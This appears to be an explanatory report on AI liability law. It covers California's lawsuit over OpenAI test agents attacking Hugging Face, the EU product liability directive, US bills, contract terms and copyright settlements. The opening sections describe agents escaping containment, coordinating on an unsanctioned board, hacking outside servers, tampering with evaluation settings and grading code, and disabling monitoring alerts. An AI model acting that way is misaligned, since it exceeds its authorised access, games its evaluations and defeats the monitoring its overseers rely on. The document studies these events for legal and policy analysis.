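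Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, later spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what the agents had done. METR (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. The agent that created the board was running out of computing budget, so it handed its work to a successor with more budget, and the successor assigned jobs to other agents. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Ajeya Cotra, who co-led the inquiry, wrote that the incident was "orders of magnitude larger and more complex" than earlier ones, according to Defense One (2026).

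California says the attack lasted about two and a half days. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July.

Early accounts said the agents were trying to steal an answer key, but METR later concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. The difference matters little to Hugging Face, whose servers the agents entered either way. It also does little to reduce OpenAI's responsibility, because a company that runs hacking agents needs to contain them whatever their goal.

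Hugging Face would still face obstacles if it sued OpenAI. The federal anti-hacking law allows victims to sue people who intentionally enter their computers without authorisation, and there is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI intended this. A negligence claim does not require intent, but California courts often refuse to award negligence damages for purely financial losses. In 2019 the state's highest court rejected claims by businesses that lost customers when a gas leak near Los Angeles drove residents from their homes, because the leak had not injured the owners or damaged their property. OpenAI could argue that the cost of investigating a break-in and rebuilding servers is the same kind of loss.

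### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning on 18 August (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*). On 25 September, it announced that it had also paused training of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. It ended that pause on 1 October, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). The second lapse came two months after the attack on Hugging Face, which suggests that the first fixes were not enough.

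OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes how the company has tightened containment since then. OpenAI now runs its most advanced training without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the barriers for weaknesses. A central system can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. As part of the same response, OpenAI now requires reviews before staff can use a model.

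California counts roughly 17,600 hostile actions in two and a half days, or about one every 12 seconds, so a system that stops agents in 35 seconds would have limited the July agents to about three more actions after the order to stop. But someone has to give that order, and OpenAI did not know about the attack until Hugging Face told it. Each day of delay allowed about 7,000 actions, so better detection would have helped much more than a faster stop control.

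Cutting off agents' internet access still leaves the company's own computers exposed. On 19 July, five agents ran commands on OpenAI's research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code, according to an OpenAI account quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #195*. Researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

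### From a warning letter to a lawsuit

State officials responded within two weeks of the disclosure. In a letter on 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 counterparts, from states including Florida, Texas and Pennsylvania, told OpenAI to protect whistleblowers and to preserve its records on the attack and any earlier intrusions. They also asked it to stop tests that prompt models to carry out advanced hacking until it could show it could run them safely. Their request allowed for tests with adequate controls. A permanent halt would be a bad idea, because a developer that never tests for hacking would not know how well a model can hack before releasing it.

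In late September a public interest law nonprofit sued OpenAI in a California court, alleging that the company had known its agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. Outsiders often struggle to bring such cases. If the nonprofit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, it will have to show that it itself lost money or property, a requirement that does not apply to the state's attorney general.

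California opened a formal investigation in August, and Attorney General Rob Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* indicates that others had already subpoenaed the company. Bonta says OpenAI answered with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

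### California v. OpenAI

California Attorney General Bonta sued on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes claims under two laws. One prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices, and the other allows the state to act against a public nuisance, which is something that harms or endangers a whole community, such as a polluted river.

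Foreseeability is central to the case. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI knew its models could behave deceptively and destructively, removed their safeguards and tested them in a flawed environment. He also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. He cites nearly a decade of OpenAI's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks.

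The alleged signs are much better evidence of carelessness than the warnings. Many companies knew in general that AI could be used for hacking, but a company that has seen its own agents escape has a specific reason to stop the test. The problem was removing the safeguards without reliable containment. Removal alone is weak evidence of carelessness, since a developer cannot measure what a model can do while a filter blocks it.

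Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The part of the complaint that introduces this figure does not explain what counts as losing control or when the cases occurred. If most occurred before July, they would strongly support his claim that OpenAI should have expected the attack. If OpenAI found most of them afterwards because it was looking harder, they would show that the danger was widespread but would be weaker evidence of what the company knew at the time.

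The nuisance claim is the less certain of the two. In 2017 a California appeals court held paint companies responsible for a public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing its dangers. That ruling helps Bonta if he can prove that OpenAI knew of the danger. But the attack on Hugging Face is over, whereas lead paint was still on the walls of thousands of houses. Bonta argues that the danger continues, alleging that OpenAI's agents also attacked code databases, information websites and foreign government databases of health records, and that any connected computer could be at risk.

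The deception claim looks simpler. OpenAI had assured the public that it monitored its tests and ran them in secure sandboxes. A court can compare those statements with the company's records, as it can in the suits over age ratings. According to Headwaters Wire, the state also alleges that OpenAI never set up the continuous monitoring that its Preparedness Framework called for. The state could therefore use the company's voluntary safety framework as evidence against it.

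California is seeking a court order that would make OpenAI change its practices and remove the alleged nuisance. It also seeks the profits from the risky conduct and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. The total penalty depends heavily on what counts as a violation. Eighty losses of control would cost the two defendants $400,000 combined, while 17,600 hostile actions would cost them $88 million. The profits will also be hard to calculate, because an internal test has no customers. The court order could matter most, since it might let the state influence how OpenAI tests its models and check whether the new containment stays in place.

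OpenAI says California's lawsuit singles it out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The company also says it has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from their instructions (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

Agents from Anthropic and Google also entered outside companies' systems. This makes California's lawsuit against OpenAI look selective, but it is a limited defence because a whole industry can be careless, as the tugboat owners in *The T.J. Hooper* were. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR testified to Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on prompts to restrain them. A judge might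 decide that this common practice falls short of reasonable care.

OpenAI's openness is a better point in its favour. In October the company reported that agents in internal use had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later it published research showing that more capable models are harder to supervise. Bonta quotes both findings against OpenAI. Other developers may conclude from this that they should publish less, which is a good reason for states to require such disclosures from all developers.

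### Negligence or strict liability?

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that US courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if the courts see AI as socially useful. Victims would then have to prove that a company was negligent in how it tested, released, monitored or protected its model. That is difficult while people still disagree about which precautions are reasonable. Calo still expects negligence law to push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security.

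The main argument for strict liability is that agents can do damage even when nobody has been especially careless. Haykel gives the example of Operator, which bought eggs despite a safeguard meant to prevent the purchase. Strict liability would spare the outsider the loss and give the company a reason to consider whether a risky test is necessary. Haykel describes a no-fault compensation fund as another way to pay victims, though a fund that charged every company the same amount would do little to reward careful ones.

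US courts apply strict liability to a few unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. They ask whether a serious risk remains even when everyone takes care, and whether the activity is uncommon. Using an agent to book a gym class would clearly fail that test, while running hundreds of hacking agents without safeguards comes much closer to meeting it. OpenAI's statement that every major lab faces the same challenge may help a plaintiff, because it implies that even careful companies cannot fully contain their agents. But the doctrine mostly concerns physical harm, so a plaintiff would have a much stronger case if agents had shut down a hospital's equipment.

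In many states, strict product liability also lets an injured bystander sue over a defective product that someone else bought. The clinic could try suing the maker of the pharmacy's agent on this basis, if a court accepted that software is a product. Strict product liability fits the Hugging Face attack poorly because OpenAI was running both models itself, one of which it had not sold to anyone.

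Proving negligence may be easier than it sounds. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, points out that courts can find fault without understanding a model's inner workings. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can reasonably infer that something was wrong with how the company built or ran it. A jury could draw a similar inference when agents in a supposedly sealed test attack another company. That inference would be harder to draw in the gym case, where the flaw in the booking software is another possible explanation.

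### California's AB 316

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that they are not to blame because the system caused the harm autonomously.

The law has a limited effect. Defendants can still present evidence on causation, on whether they could have foreseen the harm, and on the fault of others, and the law does not make anyone strictly liable. Courts would probably have rejected the defence anyway, as the Canadian tribunal did when Air Canada tried to disclaim responsibility for its chatbot. But under the law victims don't have to argue the point, and it covers users as well as companies.

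If Hugging Face sued in California, OpenAI could not defend itself by claiming that rogue agents had acted without its approval. It could still argue that it had no reason to expect hundreds of supposedly separate agents to organise themselves. In practice, this argument is close to the forbidden one, because the more independently an agent behaves, the harder its behaviour is to predict. A private lawsuit would therefore depend as much as Bonta's on what OpenAI had seen in the weeks before the attack.

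### Dividing the loss

Lior thinks the leading AI developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that companies that host or deploy a model should pay a share when their choices contribute to the harm. In the gym case, that might mean asking first whether Anthropic could have trained Claude not to exploit the flaw, and then whether OpenClaw should have asked Andrew before changing someone else's booking.

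A court might turn such judgements into damages for the clinic's spoiled vaccines. A jury might, for example, assign 40% of the fault to the pharmacy for letting its agent cancel bookings without approval, 30% to the unknown person who planted the hidden instructions, 10% to the model's developer for weak protection against them, and 20% to the clinic for sharing its booking password too widely.

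| Where the case is heard | Most the clinic can recover | Most the developer may have to pay the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| California | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| A state where each defendant pays only its own share | $50,000 | $10,000 |

California courts can make each negligent defendant pay all of a victim's recoverable economic losses. If the pharmacy went bankrupt, the clinic could collect the full $80,000 from the developer, including the attacker's share. This protects outsiders when a defendant is missing or insolvent, but it also gives lawyers a reason to sue the richest company involved, even if its part was small.

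A jury can divide fault sensibly only if it knows what each party did, and the records are spread across the companies. If the agent ran on an open model, the developer would have no record of the task. The clinic would begin its case with only the cancelled booking and the ruined vaccines as evidence.

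## What do new liability laws change?

The European Union's new product liability law compensates people, not businesses, so a patient injured by a chatbot could use it but the clinic with the spoiled vaccines could not. The law covers software, does not require proof that anyone was careless, and lets courts order companies to hand over evidence. In the United States, some legislators want to make AI companies easier to sue, while others want to shield them from lawsuits.

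### Software becomes a product

The *Directive on liability for defective products* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2024) replaces a 1985 directive under which lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product. The new directive counts software as a product however the company supplies it, so it covers a chatbot that runs on a remote server, even if customers pay nothing. This settles the question for Europe, but Judge Schulman has yet to decide it in San Francisco.

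The Directive does not treat "information", such as e-books and media files, as a product, which could still help chatbot makers. In a 2021 case, the EU's highest court held that bad advice did not make an Austrian newspaper a defective product, much as a US court had held about the mushroom encyclopedia. The newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction. A company whose chatbot gave the same advice would cite this case.

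The injured user would have the better argument, because a chatbot's software composes the advice as it runs, whereas a newspaper prints advice that a person wrote. The Directive's preamble describes software as able to cause damage "through its execution". It also says that a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. California's AB 316 rules out much the same excuse. But courts use a preamble only as guidance and are not bound by it, so the question will probably stay open until the EU's highest court decides it.

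### Who counts as the manufacturer?

A company is a manufacturer if it develops a product or puts its own name on one. If the pharmacy offered its assistant in the EU under its own brand, it would count as the manufacturer, even though another company trained the model. The model's developer could also be liable, as the maker of a defective component. A patient could claim the full amount from either company and leave them to divide the cost.

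A contract cannot take this right away from an injured person. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the Directive with JPMorgan's practice of leaving customers to bear losses caused by an AI agent. The Directive will make a company that sells an agent under its own brand liable for injuries regardless of fault, but not for lost money, so terms like JPMorgan's could remain valid.

If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can also sue its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. A distributor becomes liable if it cannot name a responsible company in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month.

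The Directive exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. Volunteers who publish a model would therefore not be liable, but a pharmacy that built its assistant on that model would be liable for defects in the model as well as in the rest of the assistant. A company that substantially modifies someone else's product, for example by retraining a general model to give medical advice, also becomes a manufacturer.

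### What makes a chatbot defective?

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how the company presents the product, who will use it and which uses are foreseeable. Those uses include some misuse, such as the predictable behaviour of children. OpenAI's argument that Adam Raine broke its terms of use would therefore be weaker in Europe.

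Warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a line under the chat box telling users to check the answers would not be enough. But releasing a better version does not by itself prove that the old one was defective. OpenAI could report that a new model handles distress better without conceding a claim about its predecessor.

Safety filters could themselves be found defective, because courts must consider whether a product meant to prevent damage has failed to do so. But even a guard model that works as advertised misses some harmful messages. The Directive sets no acceptable error rate, so judges will have to decide how much protection the public can expect from a filter.

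### Models that change after sale

A kettle maker can escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the kettle went on sale. A software company cannot use this defence if the defect comes from its own update or from its failure to supply a necessary safety update. It remains responsible for as long as it can update the product. Under these rules, OpenAI could not have defended its sycophantic April 2025 update to GPT-4o by pointing out that the original model was less sycophantic.

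A "substantial modification" creates a new product in law. Where product safety rules do not define the term, a change must meet two conditions:

- It alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee.
- It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

If the pharmacy's assistant at first gave only opening hours and later began to calculate doses, it would clearly meet both conditions. The GPT-4o update is a harder case because, although it increased the risk, OpenAI could argue that changes in tone were foreseeable. The first condition also gives companies a reason to write broad risk assessments, because a change they foresaw does not count.

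These definitions matter because the Directive covers only products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text gave the date as "after 9 December". The old directive covers products from before 9 December, so neither directive would have covered a product launched on that day. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date in May.

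A chatbot launched in 2025 stays under the EU's old product liability rules until someone substantially modifies it. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) suggests that an update may bring an older product under the new rules, but the Directive's text supports this only for substantial updates. Developers replace the models behind their chatbots so often that most chatbots will probably come under the new rules before long.

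It is less clear how the law applies if someone subscribes in 2027 to a chatbot that has not changed since 2025, because a cloud service, unlike a kettle, is not supplied in separate units that each reach the market on their own date.

A substantial modification also restarts the period in which a company can be sued. That period normally ends ten years after a product goes on sale, or 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. Within it, the injured person has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and the company responsible.

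### Which countries are ready?

The Directive takes effect through national laws, which all 27 member states must have in place by 9 December 2026. Many will probably miss the deadline. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had finished by late summer, and 12 other countries had draft laws. Another seven, including France and Ireland, had taken first steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

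Germany has since passed its law, which applies from 9 December (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). That makes at least four countries, and others may have finished during the autumn. Northern Ireland must also adopt the rules, although it is outside the EU (CMS, *Transposition Time*).

If a country misses the deadline, an injured person generally cannot rely on the Directive itself against a company. A court must still interpret existing national law in line with the Directive as far as it can, and the person may be able to claim compensation from the state for the delay, but neither is as useful as a clear right to sue the chatbot's maker.

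National laws will also differ, although the Directive aims to make them uniform. Most of the countries reviewed in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) keep a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered at the time, but Finland does not. According to Reed Smith, Finland and Sweden have also proposed wording that might make it easier for claimants to benefit from a presumption in their favour. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that such differences could lead to forum shopping, in which claimants sue wherever the law suits them best.

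### One injury under two laws

Suppose a woman in Munich takes lithium for bipolar disorder. In January 2027 she subscribes to a newly launched wellness chatbot. After she has a good month, it tells her she can stop taking the lithium at once. She stops, has a severe manic episode and spends five weeks in hospital.

The Directive covers psychological harm only if it is medically recognised and certified, affects the person's general state of health and could require treatment. Mania diagnosed by a psychiatrist would meet this test, but undiagnosed distress would not. The table compares her claim with a US negligence claim over the same events.

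| Issue | Under the Directive | Under US negligence law |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | The company made the chatbot or sold it under its own name | The company owed her reasonable care |
| Fault or defect | The chatbot was less safe than the public is entitled to expect | The company failed to take reasonable care |
| Injury | A medically recognised psychological injury | An injury that state law compensates; many states restrict claims for purely psychological harm |
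| Cause | The defect caused the relapse, which the court may presume | The company's carelessness more likely than not caused the relapse |

The biggest difference concerns fault. A company that tested its chatbot carefully, and had no reason to expect this advice, could win the case in the United States but lose it in Germany. An American plaintiff could also sue under strict product liability, if the court accepted that the chatbot was a product.

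The Directive also helps the woman get evidence. Once she shows that her claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant test results and logs, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court must presume that the chatbot was defective if the company refuses, if the chatbot broke a mandatory safety rule designed to prevent this kind of harm, or if an "obvious malfunction" caused the damage. The preamble's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. Telling a patient to stop lithium abruptly seems nearly as obvious, but the company could reply that it takes an expert to judge the advice, whereas anyone can see that a bottle has exploded.

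If the court finds a defect, and a relapse is the kind of damage that this defect typically causes, the court must also presume that the defect caused the relapse. The company can try to rebut each of these presumptions.

A further presumption applies if the case is so complex that proving it would be excessively difficult. The woman would then have to show only that a defect, or its causal link to her injury, was likely, and she would not have to explain how the model works.

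Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 25% of similar patients relapse over the same period while taking lithium and 60% relapse after stopping suddenly. Of every 60 who relapse after stopping, about 25 would have relapsed anyway, so the chance that stopping caused her relapse is 35 in 60, or 58%. That is enough in an American court, where the jury decides whether causation is more likely than not. It would normally be too low in a German court, where the judge must be much more certain. With the presumption, 58% might be enough in Germany too, so on causation the Directive may only put a German claimant in about the same position as an American one.

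An American plaintiff's lawyers could also question the company's staff under oath before trial and demand far more documents than a German court is likely to order, and a jury could award her punitive damages.

In either country, the company could argue that she should have asked her psychiatrist before stopping. In Germany it could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, even with the most advanced knowledge then available. That argument would be hard to maintain about flattery or invented facts, which researchers have documented for years, but it might work better for behaviour that no researcher had seen before.

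### What the Directive leaves out

Under the Directive, people can claim compensation for death and injury, for damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and for the loss or corruption of data that they do not use professionally. They can claim even if they did not use the product themselves. They can also recover costs that result from these harms, such as lost income, but they cannot claim for financial loss alone.

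The next table applies these limits to harms from earlier sections and a few others, as if each had happened in the EU under the new rules.

| Harm | Covered by the Directive? |
|---|---|
| A teenager's suicide after months of chats | Yes, if a defect in the chatbot caused it |
| Air Canada's false refund rule | No, because the customer lost only money |
| ChatGPT's false accusation against Mark Walters | No, because damage to reputation is not on the list |
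| Grok's sexualised pictures of a real woman | Only if they cause a medically recognised injury |
| A model that rejects loan applicants because of their race | No, because discrimination alone is not on the list |
| A leak of medical records | No, but EU data protection law has its own right to compensation |
| An agent that deletes family photos | Yes, unless the owner can restore them at no cost |
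| The attack on Hugging Face | No, because the victim is a company |

People with other losses can still sue under national laws on contracts, negligence or defamation. They would not get the Directive's presumptions.

### Why did the EU drop its AI Liability Directive?

The European Commission proposed a second law for such cases, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022, alongside its revision of the product liability rules. Claimants would still have had to prove fault, but courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant showed that a company had broken a relevant duty of care, the court could have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's harmful output.

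In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". Industry groups had argued that the AI Act and the new product liability rules made it unnecessary. The Commission was also promising to simplify its digital rules at the time, which led critics to suspect that it had given up for political reasons. Both explanations may be partly right, since governments were divided and the Commission had little reason to spend effort persuading them.

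The argument that the proposal was unnecessary works for the woman in Munich but not for someone who lost only money. If a bank's AI agent sent a customer's savings to the wrong account, the customer might have a good contract claim against the bank. Suing the model's developer would be much harder, because the customer would have to prove carelessness with whatever evidence national procedure made available. Discrimination claims face less of this difficulty, since EU equality law already shifts part of the burden of proof in many cases.

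The new product rules also leave a gap for harm during testing, because a company is not liable if it proves that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) describes how recent incidents with agents have revived the debate about harm before a product goes on sale, and interviews Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the case for new rules.

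*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the parliament's centrist parties disagree about bringing the rules back. One Green member argued, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." That is a fair reply to the claim that liability holds back innovation, but a poor example of the gap, because product liability law already covers exploding chargers.

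### The AI LEAD Act

US senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products under federal law and allow injured people, state attorneys general and the US attorney general to sue. PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* lists the bill as "Introduced" and gives four grounds for suing a developer: careless design, inadequate instructions or warnings, a broken express promise, and a defective and unreasonably dangerous product.

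Most of this resembles existing state law. The bill would mainly spare victims from having to argue that a chatbot is a product. It would also limit unfair contract terms that take away the right to sue. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* notes that the bill would cover earlier harm if the victim sued after it became law, which the firm thinks could be unfair to defendants. Families who have already sued in San Francisco might therefore not benefit unless they could file again.

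In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, Durbin and Hawley argue that companies often put getting to market quickly ahead of safety. Supporters quoted in the committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies* include the American Association for Justice, a trial lawyers' group whose members would gain from more lawsuits.

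Opponents include the libertarian magazine Reason, whose *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) warns that this bill and another of Hawley's would set back American AI and the economy. That warning seems overstated as an objection to the duty to take reasonable care, which companies generally owe their users already, but it is a stronger objection to holding companies liable even when they have been careful.

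### Would federal law override state law?

The AI LEAD Act would override state law only where the two conflict, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, which describes the act as a safety net of minimal protection. Other federal proposals would remove state rules without necessarily replacing them with new rights.

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge these laws in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the task force must persuade judges that a particular law is invalid. The department has since supported xAI against Minnesota's ban on nudification tools.

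In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that the administration considers too burdensome. It also proposed that states should not "penalize" developers when other people use their models to break the law. If Congress applied this rule to damages as well as fines, the rule could block suits like those over the Tumbler Ridge shootings. The White House wanted to preserve general state laws that protect children and consumers, but the wording would determine how far this exception protected a right to sue like the one in California's SB 243.

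Developers reasonably object to following 50 different sets of rules on testing and disclosure. That objection is weaker against negligence suits, because companies that sell cars or medicines nationwide already face such suits in every state. Congress could set one national standard for safety reports and still let injured people sue under state law.

### Caps and safe harbours

A liability cap limits how much a company must pay, while a safe harbour protects it from some claims altogether if it meets certain conditions. The Directive prohibits national caps on what injured people can recover. Germany's previous product liability law capped compensation for injuries from the same defect at €85 million.

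Two American bills would create safe harbours. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, covers AI tools for professionals such as doctors and lawyers. It would protect a developer from many claims over the tool's errors if the developer published information about how the model works and where it fails. This protection makes some sense when a doctor can check the tool's answer, but the patient could sue only the doctor, even if the model caused the mistake.

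OpenAI backed the other bill, Illinois's SB 3444, in 2026. The bill would protect developers of the most advanced models from liability for "critical harms", which include the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. To qualify, a developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, and must have published safety and transparency reports.

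These conditions are easy to meet, because California already requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks. A company could publish a poor safety plan, follow it carelessly and still qualify if its conduct fell short of recklessness. Oddly, the threshold could also block negligence claims by the families of 100 people killed in a single disaster, while still allowing a family to sue over one suicide.

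Supporters of caps and safe harbours argue that one large judgment could bankrupt a developer and deprive millions of people of a useful product. Developers receive only part of their models' benefit to society, so if they had to pay for all the harm, they might withhold products that do more good than harm. A company might make its model refuse every health question, for example, including those it answers well. A clear safe harbour could also reward precautions that courts might otherwise take years to recognise as reasonable.

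The main objection to liability caps is that they weaken the incentive to prevent the worst accidents. Suppose a developer faces a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in harm, and a $20 million safety measure would halve that chance. The measure reduces the expected harm by $50 million, so a developer that had to pay for all the harm would buy it. If liability were capped at $1 billion, the measure would save the developer only $5 million on average, which is less than it costs. A small company already faces a similar limit, because it cannot pay more than it owns. A cap therefore changes incentives most for the richest developers, who are also the most able to pay victims.

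The case for a liability cap is stronger when the law also guarantees compensation. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act limits nuclear operators' liability but requires them to carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund, which together provide about $16 billion for victims of an accident. SB 3444 would protect AI developers from liability without requiring them to pay into any such fund.

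## How do contracts and insurance divide the cost?

AI developers' contracts already cap most of what they owe their customers, so they don't need a new law to do it. If the pharmacy builds its assistant on a model from Anthropic or OpenAI, it accepts terms that leave it with nearly all the cost of a wrong answer. The main exception is copyright, where developers promise to cover many of the claims their business customers face. One settlement set the payment at about $3,000 per pirated book.

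### What customers agree to

Businesses that build on Claude accept Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*. Anthropic provides the model and its answers "as is", with no promise that they are accurate. The customer must decide whether an answer suits its purpose and whether a person should review it first. It must also warn its users to check factual statements. If the customer sues, it can recover at most what it paid Anthropic in the previous 12 months, and nothing for indirect losses such as lost profits. The cap applies even if Anthropic was negligent. Disputes go to a private arbitrator, and customers give up the right to join a class action.

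OpenAI's May 2025 business agreement had the same 12-month cap and also required arbitration. The January 2026 version keeps both, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. The 2025 agreement was a little more generous than Anthropic's, because it lifted the cap for gross negligence and OpenAI promised in it that the service would largely match its documentation. That promise would help a customer whose service stopped working as described, but probably not one whose assistant gave a single wrong dose.

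Individual users accept separate terms in OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) or Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025). The table also covers indemnities, which are promises to pay another party's legal costs or losses.

| | Anthropic, business | OpenAI, business | Anthropic, consumer | OpenAI, consumer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most the customer can recover | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | Six months' payments or $100, whichever is greater | 12 months' payments or $100, whichever is greater |
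| Developer's indemnity | Copyright and similar claims | Copyright and similar claims | None | None |
| Customer's indemnity | Claims over its data or forbidden uses | Claims over its own applications (2025 version) | Claims over almost any use | Only if the user is a business |

Someone who pays $20 a month could recover up to $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic. OpenAI users can opt out of arbitration within 30 days of opening an account and can still take individual claims to small claims court.

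Courts do not enforce every such clause. In California, a contract cannot excuse a company from liability for gross negligence or deliberate harm, and a child can usually cancel a contract. The terms also do not bind people who never agreed to them, so the daughter who took the overdose could sue the pharmacy and the developer for her full losses.

But the pharmacy might have to pay both bills. Under the 2025 agreement, OpenAI's customers had to indemnify it against outsiders' claims related to their applications, and the 12-month cap did not apply to this promise. If the daughter's family won $1 million from OpenAI over the pharmacy's assistant, OpenAI could ask the pharmacy for all of it. California courts read such promises narrowly when the protected company was careless, so the pharmacy would have a defence if OpenAI had ignored a known fault.

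OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, add restrictions for particular uses. OpenAI says its services are not meant for diagnosing or treating illness, and a customer that uses them in healthcare is responsible for obeying the relevant laws. Under the terms, users of OpenAI's agents are responsible for what the agents do, including purchases. If an agent bought eggs without permission, as Operator did, its user would have to take up the error with the bank or payment provider.

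### What Anthropic paid for

Copyright owners in the United States can claim damages within a fixed range without proving how much money they lost. The usual minimum is $750 per work, and the maximum for deliberate infringement is $150,000 per work. The main defence is fair use, which allows some copying without permission. Courts consider the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much the defendant took and the effect on the market for the original.

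In 2024 several authors sued Anthropic in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. The company had downloaded books from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. In June 2025 the judge ruled that training a language model on books was fair use, but that building a general-purpose library from pirated copies was not, according to lecture slides by the law professor Contreras (2026). Anthropic agreed in August 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case, and a judge gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026.

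The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) lists 482,460 works. A book qualified only if it had an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent and its owner had registered the copyright in time. By April, owners had claimed 91% of the works. The owners of 1,802 works opted out, so they can still sue.

Anthropic would have owed about $362 million at the minimum of $750 for each work on the list, or $72 billion at the maximum of $150,000. The court thought a verdict as large as $72 billion might not survive an appeal, which was one reason to accept a settlement of about 2% of that amount.

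The judge cut the lawyers' fees to about $101.6 million from the $187.5 million they requested, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026). After those fees and about $15 million in administration costs, roughly $3,140 would remain for each of the 440,490 works claimed by April. Authors usually share this with their publishers.

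Anthropic's settlement is better evidence of what piracy costs than of the price of AI training, though it is often described as payment for training. Anthropic has stated that neither pirate collection was in the training data of any model it released commercially. It must destroy the pirated files, and it did not get a licence to use the books. The copyright owners gave up claims over Anthropic's past downloading and copying, but they can still sue over Claude's outputs and any copying since 25 August 2025.

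### Is training on copyrighted work legal?

Dozens of other copyright suits against AI companies are moving towards decisive rulings, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in U.S. Generative AI Copyright Litigation* (2026). Courts have so far reached different conclusions.

Two days after *Bartz*, another judge in the same district also ruled for a developer, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, but took a much less favourable view of training. He thought training would usually not be fair use, because a model can flood the market with competing books even if it copies none of the books it was trained on. Meta won because the authors who sued had not produced enough evidence of this effect, known as market dilution.

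In November 2025 a Munich court held OpenAI liable to GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, according to the Copyright Alliance's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2025* (2025). ChatGPT had reproduced song lyrics almost word for word, and the court held OpenAI responsible for the output rather than the users who had asked for it.

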